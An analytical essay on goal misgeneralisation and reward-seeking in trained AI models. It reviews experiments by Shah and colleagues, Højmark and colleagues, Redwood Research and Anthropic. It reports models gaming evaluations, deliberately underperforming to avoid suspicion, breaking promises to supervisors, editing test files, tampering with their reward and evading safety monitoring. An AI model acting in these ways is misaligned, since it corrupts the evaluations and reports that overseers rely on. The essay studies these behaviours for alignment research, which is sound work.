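Shah and colleagues also show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when it doesn't coincide perfectly with the intended one in training. In one game, an agent earns 1 for each apple, loses 1 when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable. When they tested it on episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples, although no shield had ever earned it a reward. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had seen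 what happens once the monsters are gone, and they went back to collecting apples.

Continued training can correct a wrong goal, but sometimes only after the agent has done damage. Shah and colleagues trained another agent, which never stopped learning, to earn reward by chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward, and by the time it was skilled it had cleared nearly all the trees. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent wiped them out permanently.

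### An agent that sees its reward fall

The CoinRun agents never received their reward as an input. One might expect an agent that does, such as RL², to notice that something is wrong. Shah and colleagues tested such an agent in a three-dimensional world, where it had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. It received a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative reward for each incorrect one, and it could see its past rewards. In training it had a partner that knew the right order. With practice the agent could watch the partner and usually visit the spheres correctly on its first try, so it was learning the new order in each episode.

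For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, collecting one negative reward after another, but still moved skilfully around the obstacles. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of ability.

So an inner loop that receives reward need not use it to correct itself. This agent behaved as if its goal were to follow its partner, but it may instead have been aiming for the right spheres and treating the partner as a perfect guide. If partners in training were never wrong, the agent never received a negative reward after following one, so it had no practice in responding to that.

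Learning from text can go wrong in a similar way without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When a new sum had one or three unknowns, the model asked the right number of questions. When it had none, the model asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples contained questions, so they couldn't show whether the model should still ask one when there were no unknowns.

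None of these tests gives the agent a false reading of its own reward. The dopamine simulation by Wang and colleagues came close, because altering the network's reward error shifted its preferences. But the network could have been using that signal either as evidence about which option was better or as the quantity to increase. The machine that gives a delivery robot top ratings for pressing a key would distinguish these two uses, because the robot would know in advance that those ratings have nothing to do with deliveries.

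### Cheating and wanting the reward

Language models can represent the existence of a grader, which makes their goals harder to test. A model that cheats may have reward as its goal, but specification gaming doesn't require any representation of reward. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race.

Some recent cheating targets the evaluation itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) review several cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers for one task, but handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious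 if anyone checks". Both are cases of specification gaming, but Claude Mythos also gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion, so a simple desire for the highest score doesn't explain its behaviour.

A model that changed the reward signal itself would be stronger evidence of reward optimisation. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner thinks this supports his view that trained systems won't mainly try to increase their reward signal. But a model can seek reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects the grader to score highly. Turner accepts that the experiment didn't cover this, and says that nobody knows a reliable way to test why an AI took a particular action.

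### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, approach the problem by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. A model that is trying to satisfy its grader should act differently when it believes that the grader rewards something else. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition is broader than Turner's idea of a reward optimiser, because the model doesn't have to give up the task. OpenAI notes in its summary of the work that the definition also covers a model that seeks approval only to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

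The method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which the grader and another party prefer opposite things. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model expands the description into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They state what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it.
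3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model under test on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each style appears. The tasks don't mention anyone's preferences.

Let R be the share of answers that use style f, with G for the grader and D for the other party. The measure of reward-seeking is

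$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(G\text{ wants }f,\;D\text{ doesn't})-\operatorname{logit}R(D\text{ wants }f,\;G\text{ doesn't})$$

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm allows for the fact that a share near 0 or 1 has little room to move, so a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% count as about the same.

The documents describe two parties in direct conflict, so that a model can't please both. In early trials the documents described only one party, but models may infer one party's wishes from another's. For example, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions.

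To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on all four sets of coding tasks for the copies trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. For the copy trained to please users, it worked on only one set, and on the others the model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this copy had learned its preference poorly, partly because the original model already favoured graders. That is plausible, but the method has clearly worked for only two of the three targets.

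### What happened during one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions.

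Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over each of the other parties as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This helps to rule out the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, which should have widened all six gaps. The increase was pronounced on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. The increase was also measured in a single training run, so other runs could differ.

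Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict over honesty. In this task, the model can finish its work only with a certain editing tool, and to get access it has to promise a supervisor that it won't use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
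|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so most of the late gap came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. Both kinds of document made the early checkpoint more honest, and the researchers suspect this was simply because it had read so much about honesty. The gap was also small early in training and large later in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

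These results are good evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in normal use. Fine-tuning on millions of words may change a model in unintended ways. The tasks were mostly short, and the models didn't always recall the documents while working on them. A model might also respond even more strongly to something the researchers didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

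### Training on tasks that reward cheating

The same method can help distinguish a habit of cheating from a more general interest in reward. Redwood Research had trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored only on whether the tests passed. Both learned to edit the test files. If this were just a narrow habit, their beliefs about which style the grader prefers shouldn't affect how they write a list.

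Højmark and colleagues found that it did affect them. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks that the models had learned, so the larger shift suggests that at least gpt-oss-120b had picked up a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Redwood Research independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

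Other researchers have found that training on open cheating can increase misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues link this to a conflict between what training rewards and what the developer wants. Inoculation prompting can reduce that conflict by telling the model during training to misbehave. The reward stays the same, but cheating no longer goes against instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this prevents some of the spread, though the trained model may still generalise in undesirable ways. If they are right, what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how the developer describes the rewarded behaviour.

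Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports a larger experiment, in which the company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments known to allow cheating. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It behaved well where there was no clear grader. Anthropic describes the model as seeking reward in the current episode, and found no sign of the more general misbehaviour that other experiments had produced.

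The model's tampering with its reward goes beyond specification gaming, because it acted on the reward signal instead of finding an odd solution to the task. Its good behaviour elsewhere also fits an interest in reward, since a model with a general tendency to cause harm should sometimes do so without a grader. This evidence doesn't show what the model would do if it met a new kind of grader after training, or came to believe that a grader was always evaluating it.

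### What a model's reasoning can establish

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can appear to show their motives. The o3 checkpoints sometimes reasoned explicitly about graders. In one run of the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership would treat a broken promise as a serious failure. It considered whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and then planned to make the promise and break it.

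Such a passage shows that the model was thinking about the grader, but not why it cared. Turner lists several things a model might mean when it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward. It may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Any of these could produce the same sentence and the same action.

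Models can also think about graders without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that found signs of awareness of grading in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers altered the activations that represented the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence than reasoning text that the model was using information about the grader, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted reward or was using its idea of the grader to work out what the task required.

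Stating the conflict in the prompt creates a further problem, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. According to the prompt in one run, graders preferred double quotation marks and leadership preferred single ones. The late o3 checkpoint considered whether the exercise was testing if it would obey the higher authority even if that lowered its grade, and it chose single quotes. The model appears to have rejected the grader, but it may equally have been trying to please a different grader that it imagined was judging the test.

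The results of such prompts were correspondingly unstable. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had gone through safety training, sided with the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added one short line that tends to make models think about being tested, GPT-5.5 sided against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

The prompt-based tests also did not show the increase in reward-seeking that appeared with the fine-tuned documents, and neither did the model's stated reasoning. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the reasoning of both the early and late checkpoints mentioned satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of runs. Searching the computer for grading files, a possible sign of reward-seeking, did become more common on these tasks.

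Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint's longer reasoning about tests obscured the trend. The checkpoint had also become worse at following prompt instructions in general, which would shrink the measured gaps. But the researchers had expected reward-seeking to increase, and they treat the lack of a measured increase as a fault of the prompts. A reader without that expectation could trust both methods somewhat less because they disagree. The best reason to prefer the document-based method is that the gaps between parties other than the grader stayed flat.

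### Turner's conditions for a decisive result

To disprove Turner's prediction, a system in these experiments would have to pass his 70% test after standard training alone, and also try to influence the reward signal, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The o3 experiment is relevant to whether a model would choose reward over the task, though it wasn't designed to test this. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty but that leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise in 91% of runs by not using the tool it needed to finish. It may have been choosing reward over the task, but an honest model would do the same, and the early checkpoint, which responded much less to the grader, kept its promise in 76% of runs. The experiment also gave the model no reason to influence the reward signal.

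Redwood Research's models interfered with the files that determined their reward. Whether they were influencing the signal or completing the task in an unintended way depends on how we define the task. The later tests of coding style don't help us decide, because the models could write working code in either style and never had to give up the task.

None of these results clearly meets all of Turner's conditions. Anthropic's model comes closest, because it tampered with its reward and was willing to act against the wishes of users and developers to get reward. However, Anthropic chose its training environments because they were open to cheating, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is standard training. The 70% condition also requires tests in which the model must choose between reward and completing a task, repeated across many kinds of work. A willingness to do harmful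 things for reward doesn't establish that rate, since a model can cheat whenever cheating brings reward and still prefer to finish the task when there is nothing else to gain.

Turner has made a second prediction that would be even harder to overturn, since researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that a model seeks reward because it has read that clever AIs do so. They could repeat a successful result with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, reinforcement learning or cheating for reward. They could also remove the stereotype of reward-seeking AI from an existing model by a method already known to be reliable, or show by some other credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone had produced the behaviour.
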